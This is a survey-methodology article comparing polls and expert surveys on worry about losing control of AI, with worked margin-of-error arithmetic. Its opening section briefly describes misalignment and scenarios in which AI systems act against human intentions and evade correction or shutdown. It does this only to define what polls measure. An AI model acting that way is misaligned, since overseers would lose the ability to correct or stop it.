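# Survey measures of worry about losing control of AI: the public and the experts

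## What does it mean to lose control of AI, and how can a survey measure worry about it?

Losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found computing, all raised this worry decades ago. Since the 2010s, pollsters have asked the general public about it, and researchers have asked AI scientists and forecasters. The published figures range from a few percent to almost 90 percent. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, but much of it arises because the questions measure different things under similar names and because pollsters recruit respondents in different ways.

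### What counts as losing control

Experts share a rough idea of what losing control of AI means, but they have no agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review for policymakers, describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for companies that build such models sets a lower bar. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it says the risk comes from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include a loss of control that lasts only a day.

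Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went through the literature and found definitions that differ on almost every point that matters. A bill in the US Senate would count a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which is not a high threshold. Other writers reserve the term for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Stix and colleagues sort the scenarios by how much damage they do and how hard they are to stop, and arrive at three degrees:

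- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as can be, human extinction being the example.

Someone who tells an interviewer that AI might "get out of control" could mean any of these, and the interviewer will usually not find out which.

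The cause that specialists discuss most is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers intended. They worry about it chiefly in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. But people could also lose control without any AI system resisting them, by handing over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and sets it aside to concentrate on the active kind, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both. The distinction affects what a poll measures. In October 2026, pollsters for ABC News and the Washington Post asked about the risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.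 That question comes close to the passive kind but doesn't cover the active kind at all.

Polls often mix loss of control with misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, such as fraud with a cloned voice or automated government surveillance. A question about whether "AI will harm people" covers both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) avoided this problem by asking separately about AI models that act on their own and about people who use the models against others. The two categories can still overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control.

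Loss of control over AI is one possible cause of human extinction. Humans could also lose control and survive, though they might suffer severe disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses its power to decide its own future. Expert surveys often combine that outcome with extinction in a single question. Humans could also die out for reasons unrelated to AI. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let Americans choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Even a question about extinction "due to AI" doesn't distinguish between a machine acting alone and a person using one to design a pathogen.

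Surveys can also measure how much control people feel they have over AI in their own lives, as the Pew Research Center does. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report that 57% of US adults think they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and that 61% would like more control over how it is used. That 61% could include both people who can't switch off the AI summaries on their phones and people who expect a machine takeover. The figure doesn't distinguish between them, so citing it as fear of runaway AI is a mistake.

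### The kinds of question

Pollsters use about seven response formats, or kinds of answer a question allows. Some record feelings, some record beliefs about the world, and some record priorities. Each is prone to its own kind of error.

A worry scale runs from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one to ask about future AI systems threatening human survival. Answers on this scale reflect feelings that combine how likely an event seems with how bad it would be, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it. The typical error comes from prompting. The question raises a danger that respondents may not have thought about all year, and it takes some detachment to answer that human survival is not a concern. A headline figure can also combine different levels of concern,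 as Quinnipiac's 73% does by adding the 38% who are very concerned to the 35% who are only somewhat concerned.

Pollsters use agree-or-disagree statements, such as "AI will have unintended outcomes that are harmful", to measure what people believe. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, can distort the answers. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have unintended outcomes that are harmful, and 51.7% agreed that it will have unintended outcomes that are valuable. These shares add up to 121%, so if the same people answered both items, at least 21% agreed with both. Acquiescence would produce this overlap, but the overlap does not prove acquiescence, because a person can reasonably hold both views. Careful pollsters guard against acquiescence by including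 some statements that point the other way, or by asking which of two opposed statements is closer to the respondent's view.

Some survey questions ask people to rate likelihood instead of agreement, using categories such as "almost certain", "significant risk", "moderate risk" and "low risk". These answers are closer to a belief about probability than answers on a worry scale. But two people who see the same chance of harm may call it "moderate" and "significant", and people with no firm view often choose the middle categories. The reported total also depends on which categories the reporter combines. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), on a survey for Politico, reported that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity, but the total passes half only if it includes the 26% who chose "moderate risk".

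Surveys can avoid vague words by asking for a number. The typical wording is "What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" AI researchers and their followers informally use "P(doom)" for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People who quote theirs often leave out what they count as doom, by what year, and whether the figure assumes that somebody builds human-level AI first. A survey question can specify all three, but the answers are harder to interpret. They cluster on round numbers, with many people writing 5% or 10% and hardly anyone writing 7%. An answer of 50% can mean an even chance or just "I have no idea". People also find it hard to distinguish very small chances, so 1% may stand for one in a hundred or one in a million.

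A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of several options. Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, AI that humans use to do harm or autonomous AI agents that do harm, and 33% picked the agents. Respondents who were very worried about both still had to pick one, so the 33% shows only how many considered autonomous agents the greater concern, not how many worry about them.

People can rate human control of AI as important without worrying that it will be lost, just as they can think air traffic control is extremely important and still fly without fear. A new poll from the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, included a typical importance question. It asked how important it is for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports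 that about eight in ten adults answered "extremely" or "very". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) says that eight in ten think the government "should prioritize" it, which suggests a ranking. But respondents did not have to choose between goals, and about as many rated protecting workers just as highly. They did not rate every goal this highly, however, as only about half gave technological innovation the same rating.

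An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words. Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason, and 17% of them, or roughly one in ten of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI. This kind of question measures salience, which is how readily a concern comes to mind without prompting. It will miss people who fear loss of control but thought first of another risk, such as cheating in schools. The result also depends on how staff sort the answers into categories. One reply that Pew filed under control begins "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", and the respondent was thinking of legislators at least as much as of machines.

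In most of these formats, the pollster has to decide whether to offer an option such as "not sure". The Napolitan News Service (2025) offered it when asking 1,000 American voters whether AI poses a serious threat to national security. Of those voters, 41% said yes, 23% said no and 36% said they were not sure. Without that option, many of the unsure voters would have guessed, and the poll would have reported their guesses as opinions. Depending on those guesses, the "yes" share could have been anywhere from 41% to 77%.

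Earlier questions can also affect how people answer later ones. Fox News warns in a method note that question wording and order can influence results. A split-ballot experiment measures the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to random groups within one survey. Because the groups are random, any gap larger than chance would produce comes from the wording.

### Who gets asked

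A poll of a thousand people can describe a country if they are a fair sample of it. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Pew uses a Postal Service address file that covers an estimated 90 to 98% of Americans. It writes to a random set of households, encloses a small payment, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel. For its June 2025 AI survey, Pew sampled 5,737 panel members, and 5,023 of them (88%) responded. The response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined an earlier invitation or has since dropped out.

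An opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online and for small rewards, is cheaper than a probability sample. The company weights their answers afterwards so that the sample resembles the population. If people under 30 make up 10% of those who answered but 20% of all adults, each of their answers counts double. YouGov, the online pollster that conducted the CBS News poll, weighted answers by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Probability samples need weighting too, but opt-in panels depend on it much more. Weighting corrects only for the characteristics it includes. If people who join online panels follow AI news more closely than others of the same age, education and politics, the CBS poll's weights won't correct for that.

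The margin of error covers the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample it is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share who gave an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier that makes the range catch the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. Take n = 1,000 and p = 50%, which is where the margin is widest. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25, dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, the square root is about 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. Napolitan states exactly this margin for its 1,000 voters. Because n sits under a square root, it takes four times as many people to halve the margin. Subgroups fare worse: a figure for 200 young adults within the same poll carries about 7 points either way.

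Weighting widens the margin of error because some respondents count more than others. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect and multiply the margin by its square root. The methodology page of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68. The correction raises the margin from 2.7 to 3.5 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 790 people.

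The margin of error for the difference between two polls is larger than the margin for either poll. For two simple random samples of 1,000 with answers near 50%, it is about 4.4 points, so a change from 48% to 51% could be due to sampling error.

These calculations don't account for errors from question wording or from people refusing to take part. For an opt-in panel, even the stated margin is valid only if weighting has made the panel behave like a random sample.

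Pointer (2026), in *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* on the website California Insider, reported that 88% of respondents to a May 2026 readers' poll agreed that AI development is advancing faster than our ability to control it. The Epoch Times, an American newspaper, had surveyed its own readers by email and social media over two days and received 1,063 responses. Putting those figures into the formula gives a margin of 2 points. The result would look more precise than most national polls, but that margin is meaningless because nobody selected the respondents at random. They chose to follow one newspaper and then chose to answer a survey about AI, which people with strong feelings on the subject are more likely to do. A million responses would shrink the calculated margin to under a tenth of a point but would not reduce this bias.

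The poll describes the views of those 1,063 people, and its results can't be generalized to California or the United States. Nearly all the statements in Pointer's account are pessimistic, so people's tendency to agree with statements they are given could explain part of the 88%. But when given the optimistic statement that humans will be able to maintain control over increasingly advanced AI systems, 69% disagreed and about 11% agreed, so their pessimism was mostly genuine.

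### Why experts are harder to sample

It is harder to define who belongs in a survey of AI experts than in one of US adults, because nobody has a list of the world's AI experts or an agreed rule for drawing one up. Such a list might include everyone who has published at a large machine-learning conference, engineers at the leading companies who publish nothing, or economists who study automation. AI Impacts, a research group known for its surveys of the field, writes to authors at leading conferences, which is a defensible choice but not the only one. Weighting can't correct for a poor choice, because there is no census of experts to weight towards.

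The average answer in an expert survey depends on which experts are sampled, because experts disagree. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI safety specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and other machine-learning researchers put it at 2%. If one in ten people in the sample is a specialist, the average is 4.8%. If half are specialists, the average is 16%, even though no one has changed their opinion.

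Some researchers instead survey superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that have since been resolved. This gives researchers a clear criterion for choosing participants, based on forecasting skill rather than knowledge of AI.

Expert surveys usually ask for probabilities, and the answers are lopsided. Many people give low numbers, a few give very high ones, and nobody can go below zero. If nine people answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 90%, the median (the middle answer when they are ranked) would be 5%, and the mean (their sum divided by nine) would be 16%. If the highest answer were 50% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to under 12% but the median would stay the same. Real surveys show a similar gap. In the one AI Impacts ran in 2023, researchers' answers on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years had a median of 5% and a mean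 of 14.4%. The median doesn't show how worried the most worried researchers are. The mean does reflect their answers, but it gives careless answers the same weight as considered ones.

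## How many Americans say they are worried, and why do polls from the same weeks differ?

In a Quinnipiac University poll from late September 2026, about three in four Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and just under four in ten were very concerned. Four other US polls from about the same weeks covered related fears, and their headline figures ranged from 61% to about 80%. In a poll from early June, only 27% of voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Most of this spread comes from what the pollsters asked and how they counted the answers.

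### The five polls

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Most coverage gave only the top three answers on the poll's risk scale. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September.

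Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. Quinnipiac normally has live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, as Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) describes for a May survey. At the end of September, Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters, with results reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The fifth is the AP-NORC poll on what the government should treat as important.

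All of these polls were taken in months when AI was prominent in the news. Blaze Media pointed out that Public First conducted its interviews just as current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were warning in news reports that AI could kill everyone.

| Pollster | When and whom | What it asked about | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults, telephone | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
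| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% | The Express Tribune; Landymore |
| YouGov for CBS | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults, online | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | "Most" worry | CBS News |
| AP-NORC | Autumn 2026, adults | Importance of the US government ensuring that AI stays under human control | Extremely or very important: about 80% | Los Angeles Times |
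| Bryson Gillette | End of September, 1,000 registered voters | How much control humans would keep over superintelligent AI if it were built | Little or none: 61% | Mousicos |

The wordings in the table come from a press release and news reports, so they may differ by a few words from what respondents heard or read. Differences that small can affect how people answer.

### Why chance can't explain the gaps

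Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63% are ten points apart. Each poll has its own margin of error, 3.5 points for Quinnipiac and 2.2 for Politico, and the margin for the difference between them combines the two:

margin of the difference = √(3.5² + 2.2²) = √17.09 ≈ 4.1 points

If both polls had measured the same share of the population, their results would fall within about four points of each other 95 times out of 100, allowing for sampling error. A ten-point gap would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 such pairs of polls.

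The Politico poll's margin of error is probably too small. The standard formula for a simple random sample of 2,064 people gives 2.2 points, which is the published figure, so Public First seems to have left out the loss of precision from weighting. Quinnipiac includes that loss. Its published margin for 1,202 people is 3.5 points, whereas the formula alone would give 2.8. If weighting reduced precision as much in the Politico poll as in Quinnipiac's, the Politico margin would be about 2.7 points and the margin of error for the difference between the polls would be about 4.4, still less than half of the gap.

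The gap between Bryson Gillette's 61% and AP-NORC's roughly 80% is even larger, at about 19 points. AP-NORC polls typically have a margin of error a little under four points, such as the 3.8 points reported for a September 2025 survey of 1,183 adults (AP-NORC, 2025). Even with generous allowances, chance accounts for about five of the 19 points.

Polls can also produce similar percentages from different questions. Politico's 63% is the share who see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, while Bryson Gillette's 61% is the share who think people would have little or no control over a type of AI that doesn't exist yet. The two figures are within sampling error of each other, but they don't confirm a single finding because they measure different opinions.

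Differences in who answered are harder to rule out. People who pick up a call from an unknown number may differ from people who fill in online surveys, and Bryson Gillette polled registered voters while the others polled all adults. Weighting removes some of these differences, and AP-NORC (2026) weighted its July poll by the same characteristics that YouGov used for CBS, plus region. The remaining differences could plausibly move a result by a few points, but a shift of 19 points would be surprising.

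### Five questions about five different things

None of the five questions measures how much people worry about a full loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them.

The CBS question comes closest to describing loss of control, since it specifies AI models acting on their own. But its phrase "harm people" covers a chatbot that talks one person into something dangerous as well as a machine takeover, and a respondent can worry about the first while dismissing the second. The Quinnipiac and Politico questions cover only very severe damage but don't specify its cause, so their figures may include people who are worried about misuse.

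Bryson Gillette's question is the only one directly about control, and it doesn't mention harm. The survey defined superintelligent AI as a system that outthinks people in almost every field, including science, strategy and persuasion. Many people may have simply inferred from that definition that nobody stays in charge of something that can out-plan and out-argue them. They may be terrified by that conclusion, or they may think nobody will ever build such a system. Mousicos also combines "little" and "no" control into one figure, 61%. The split would be worth knowing, because the situation might be recoverable if people kept a little control over superintelligence, but not if they kept none.

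AP-NORC asked how important a goal is for government, and people can endorse the goal without being worried. Its figure of roughly 80%, although the highest in the table, is therefore the weakest evidence of worry.

The choice of verb matters too. Quinnipiac's release describes concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, so a respondent has to accept only that a threat is possible. Politico's "could destroy" refers to the catastrophe itself. Some people could reasonably be somewhat concerned about a potential threat and still rate the risk of destruction as very small.

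None of the published wordings sets a date. Quinnipiac refers to "future" systems, and The Express Tribune says the Politico question was about AI "eventually" destroying humanity. Any disaster is more likely over a longer period, so an open-ended question should draw more pessimistic answers than one about the next ten years. The 17% who chose "almost certain" could include both people who expect AI to destroy humanity within a decade and people who think any species that builds something smarter than itself will eventually die out. Asking respondents how likely this is by 2036 would separate the two groups.

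Bryson Gillette's question specifies no date and applies only if companies build superintelligent AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey a year earlier in which a majority of American adults believed superhuman AI would be developed. But the two majorities may not be the same people, so the share of Americans who expect superintelligence to arrive and also expect to lose control of it could be well below 61%.

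### Being concerned and thinking it likely

The lowest figure of the year for a related fear comes from a question about likelihood. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. The Argument, an online magazine, ran the poll from 29 May to 3 June. Neither a possible shift in opinion over the summer nor the restriction to registered voters seems enough to explain the 46-point gap between Jain's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73%.

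The same opinion can count as worry in one poll but not in another. For example, a woman might think there is a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity in her children's lifetime. She would tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because a 5% chance of losing everyone is appalling, and tell AP-NORC that human control is extremely important. Both polls would count her among the worried. If The Argument asked whether extinction is likely, she would say no, because 5% is not likely in the ordinary sense of the word, and that poll would count her among those who don't expect extinction. Given Public First's list of risk levels, she would hesitate between "moderate" and "very small", so her place in the Politico figure would depend on how she reads "moderate".

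People like her could by themselves account for most of the gap between 27% and 73%. Their number is unknown, because counting them would require asking the same respondents both a concern question and a probability question and publishing the answers side by side.

Headlines often present ratings of risk as reports of fear. Landymore's title calls a majority of Americans "terrified" of AI, but respondents to the Politico item he cites rated a risk, not how frightened they were. Some of the 26% who chose "moderate" may be frightened, and others may have picked the middle of the scale without being very worried.

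### Where the count stops

Pollsters who offer four or five graded answers have to decide which ones to add together for the headline figure. The cut-point is the place on the scale where they stop adding, and moving it changes the result more than any other choice in these polls.

| Answers counted as worried | Quinnipiac | Politico |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest answer only | 38% (very concerned) | 17% (almost certain) |
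| The strongest two | 73% (adds somewhat concerned) | 37% (adds significant risk) |
| The strongest three | 87% (adds not so concerned) | 63% (adds moderate risk) |

The ten-point gap between the headlines comes from comparing two answers from Quinnipiac with three from Politico. The gap is 36 points if two answers are counted from each poll, and 21 if only the strongest is counted. None of these comparisons is the correct one, because the polls used different scales, and "somewhat concerned" is not equivalent to "significant risk."

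The middle answer, "moderate," is the hardest to interpret. Blaze Media calls it the most prominent answer among both Republicans and Democrats, and it was the most common answer overall, at 26%. Counting it as worry produces the reported majority of Americans who see a risk to humanity. It is equally accurate to say that more Americans rate the risk as moderate or lower (48%) than as significant or higher (37%). If only half of those who answered "moderate" were counted as worried, the share worried would be 50%.

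Quinnipiac's scale offers two levels of concern and two levels of unconcern but no neutral answer, so people in the middle have to choose a side. "Somewhat concerned" is probably the easier choice, especially when talking to an interviewer, and some of the 35% who chose it would probably have picked a neutral answer if Quinnipiac had offered one. The data behind the 73% headline could also be reported as 60% of Americans being less than very concerned.

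The stronger answers are the better single measure of serious worry because they exclude people who chose the mildest form of agreement. In one poll, 38% of adults were very concerned, and in the other, 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty. The figures are this close partly by luck, but in both polls somewhat more than a third of adults were seriously worried.

### People without an opinion

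The four published answers on the Politico scale add up to 85%, and the remaining 15% presumably said they didn't know. The poll did record that answer on its question about pausing AI development, where Blaze Media reports that 22% didn't know. The four published answers to Quinnipiac's question about human survival add up to 98%, which leaves 2% with no answer.

This difference alone could account for the ten-point gap. Take the people without an answer out of both polls and recalculate:

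Politico: 63 / 85 = 74%

Quinnipiac: 73 / 98 = 74%

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because it assumes that the undecided would have divided in the same way as everyone else. Politico's figure could have been anywhere from 63%, if all of them had leaned towards a low risk, to 78%, if none had. The two questions also differ in all the ways described above, and the effects of those differences may happen to cancel out. Still, the 15% who were undecided are the first thing to consider in explaining why Politico found less worry than Quinnipiac.

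Quinnipiac's question may have drawn so few non-answers partly because it asked about a feeling. People usually know how concerned they are, even about things they don't understand. In the same interviews, 13% offered no opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives, and 12% offered none when asked to compare two sources of harm. Those questions require a judgement about the world. People may not know how large a risk is, and "I don't know" is a sensible reply to a question that specialists can't settle either.

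The interview method also affects the results. An online form may or may not show a "don't know" button, and people click it when it is there. Telephone interviewers commonly don't offer the option and record it only when someone volunteers it. In AP-NORC's September 2025 poll, almost nobody answered "don't know" when asked whether the country was heading in the right direction. Most Americans have a view on that, so this is less surprising than it would be for a question about superintelligence. If AP-NORC's question about human control drew as few "don't know" answers, some of the roughly 80% would have chosen "not sure" on a form that offered it.

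### Who pays for the question

Organisations with a cause influence what people are asked more than how they answer. Quinnipiac is a university, CBS and Politico are news organisations, and the Associated Press and NORC fund AP-NORC polls themselves. All of them want attention for their polls, but none has an obvious stake in whether the public fears AI. Bryson Gillette, by contrast, sells communications work, which is a reason to read its wording closely but not evidence that the 61% figure is wrong.

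The AI Policy Institute polls the public to inform policymakers, and the title of its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows which conclusion it draws. The institute reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. That is only about six points above AP-NORC's figure of about 80%, which also concerns keeping AI under human control. The gap gives a rough idea of how much a poll's sponsor affects its results, but some or all of it could reflect differences between likely voters and adults in general.

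More importantly, both questions offer people a safeguard without mentioning any drawbacks. An off switch might be less popular if it made AI services more expensive or let a rival country pull ahead. Any pollster who asks about a safeguard this way will get a figure around 80%, whoever funds the poll, so a group that wants a large number only has to choose that kind of question.

### How to separate the causes

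The Quinnipiac and Politico questions differ in the outcome asked about, the kind of answer requested, the number of steps on the scale, the handling of "don't know", the method of interviewing and the dates, which are at least nine days apart. The published figures therefore can't show how much of the ten-point gap each difference explains.

Split-ballot experiments could test how question wording affects the results. A pollster could ask half of a sample how concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival, and the other half how likely they think it is. A second experiment could offer a "moderate" option to only half the sample, and a third could do the same with "don't know." Published accounts of the five polls give only one version of each question, so the effects of wording have to be inferred.

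Pollsters already use the technique for a smaller purpose. In its September 2025 poll, AP-NORC gave half of its sample the answer options in reverse order. People tend to favour the first option they see on a screen and the last one they hear on the telephone, and reversing the list for half of them cancels out both tendencies. The pollster then publishes the combined results, which keeps the order from skewing the average but doesn't show readers how large the effect was.

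Cost is probably one reason why experiments on wording are rarer. If Quinnipiac's 1,202 respondents were split in two, each half would have 601 people. The margin of error for the difference between the halves would be about 5.7 points by the simple formula, and about 7 after allowing for weighting. A poll of that size would probably detect an effect as large as the ten-point gap, but it could easily miss one of five points. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, a pollster would need about 1,570 people in each half before allowing for weighting, or about 4,700 in total after. That is four times the usual size, and few news organisations will pay for such a poll to test their own questions.

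The experiments would be worth the money particularly for measuring the effect of offering "don't know" as an answer. If it lowered the worried share by ten points, most of the disagreement between the September polls would disappear, and much of the apparent public alarm would turn out to be people guessing when pressed.

### Which Americans worry more

Americans divide less by party over this fear than over most political questions. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The subgroup sizes are unpublished, but if each group had about 700 people, the margin of error for the difference would be about five points, so the gap is probably real.

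The gap depends on the cut-point too. Blaze Media gives each answer separately for the two groups of voters:

| Answer | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 26% | 17% |
| Moderate risk | 29% | 27% |

At the top of the scale there is no difference at all. Almost the whole gap lies in the second answer, where Harris voters are nine points ahead. A reporter who counted only the people who are almost certain would write that the fear is perfectly bipartisan, and one who counted the top two answers would find 43% against 34%. (The three answers add up to 72% and 61%, slightly more than the 70% and 60% in The Express Tribune. Rounding can explain the difference for Trump voters but hardly the one for Harris voters, so one of the published figures is probably a little off.)

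CBS News also found that views on AI do not closely follow age or partisanship. They varied more with expectations about work, and people who think AI will take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other respects. In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans agreed that keeping AI under human control is important, but the parties differed more on the speed of development.

Figures by age and sex are scarcer. The Express Tribune mentions concern across gender and age groups in the Politico poll but gives no numbers. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60 about how fast AI is developing, contrary to the common view that older people are more anxious. The same pattern can't be assumed for loss of control, because young people may worry more about their first job. In April, Fox News listed women without a college degree among the most negative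 groups, with 60% holding an unfavourable view of AI, but people can dislike AI for reasons unrelated to losing control of it.

Published accounts of the five polls don't break down results by how much people use AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) does group its respondents by use, from people who had not used AI in the past month to heavy users who did so many times or almost every day. Even if heavy users were less worried, a single survey couldn't show whether familiarity had reduced their worry or whether people who distrust AI avoid it.

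## Has the worry grown, and did the events of 2026 change it?

Between 2015 and 2023, Americans became more worried that AI could end the human race. The worry eased in 2024 and returned in the first half of 2025. By September 2026 it was far higher among liberals than three years earlier, but no higher among conservatives. It is much harder to say whether the events of summer 2026 contributed to this, because no pollster appears to have published national figures for the same question from just before and just after them.

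### Why the wording has to stay the same

Changing a question can move a result by tens of percentage points, far more than opinion usually moves in a year. Measuring a trend therefore requires asking the same kind of sample the same question with the same answer options.

Two polls that the firm Ipsos ran for the news agency Reuters don't show whether worry has grown, because they asked different questions. In May 2023, 61% of 4,415 adults said AI poses risks to humanity, according to HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*. In August 2025, Futurism reports, 67% of a sample of about the same size said AI will have consequences beyond our control, and in answer to a separate question, 47% called it bad for humanity. Comparing the 61% with the 67% would suggest that worry rose by six points, while comparing it with the 47% would suggest that worry fell by 14.

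Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare. Two of the few recurring surveys it found, both by YouGov, ask about the automation of people's jobs and about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. No long-running US question seems to ask explicitly about loss of control. The closest ones ask whether AI could end the human race, which is only the worst possible outcome of losing control.

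### The record since 2015

The earliest reading comes from Monmouth University, which in 2015 asked Americans how worried they were that artificially intelligent machines could one day put the human race's existence at risk. About 44% were worried, including 16% who were very worried. When Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question with 805 people, 55% were worried. If the 2015 sample was about as large, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five points, so the rise was almost certainly real. But two readings eight years apart can't show when worry rose. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three months before Monmouth published the second figure, and people may have started worrying then or years earlier.

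Between those two polls, in 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans through YouGov for GovAI, a research centre at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which according to AI Impacts meant machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of such machines existing by 2028. Asked to suppose that they could exist one day and to say how good or bad they would be for humanity in the long run, 26% expected a good outcome, 21% expected a neutral one and 18% didn't know. GovAI reports that 22% expected a bad outcome and another 12% an extremely bad one, possibly human extinction.

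That 12% is a useful baseline, but it isn't comparable with any later series. Zhang and Dafoe asked which outcome people expected, while YouGov asked how concerned they were about extinction. YouGov's finding that 46% of Americans were concerned in 2023 therefore doesn't show that the fear had almost quadrupled in five years.

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to possible machine minds, runs a survey called AIMS. Its *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that Americans expected more harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021, but had also become more inclined to see AI systems as having minds and to care how people treat them. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran AIMS again in 2025, but the trend results it describes cover only 2021 and 2023.

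YouGov has the fullest series of polls on extinction. In *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), it asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In November, the figures were 18% and 25%. The combined share fell to 36% in a poll that ended in early December 2024, though it was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. YouGov (2025) then reported a combined share of 37% for March 2025 and 43% for the end of June.

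The fall from 43% to 36% is too large to be chance. The later six-point rise is less certain. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June 2025 poll. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is about 5.7 points, just below the rise. The 46% in the first reading may also be a little high. YouGov notes that the question came last of three in that poll. The poll also asked about a six-month pause in AI development, which could have made people think of danger.

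In early 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* reported that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That wording also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so the figure can't be used to tell whether worry about AI had risen or fallen since June 2025.

| | Monmouth University: worried that AI could threaten human existence | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
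|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 44% | | |
| 2021 | | | 37% |
| 2022 | | | 38% (December) |
| 2023 | 55% | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 52% (August) |
| 2024 | | 36% (December) | 51% (August) |
| 2025 | | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 50% (June) |
| 2026 | | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% (September) | 52% (June) |

### Fear of extinction and general unease

The last column comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) and measures something broader. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021 it described AI differently, as computer programs that learn human tasks, so the strictly comparable series starts in December 2022. The one big change came later. The concerned share jumped 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months when millions of people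 first tried a chatbot, and has stayed within two points of 52% since.

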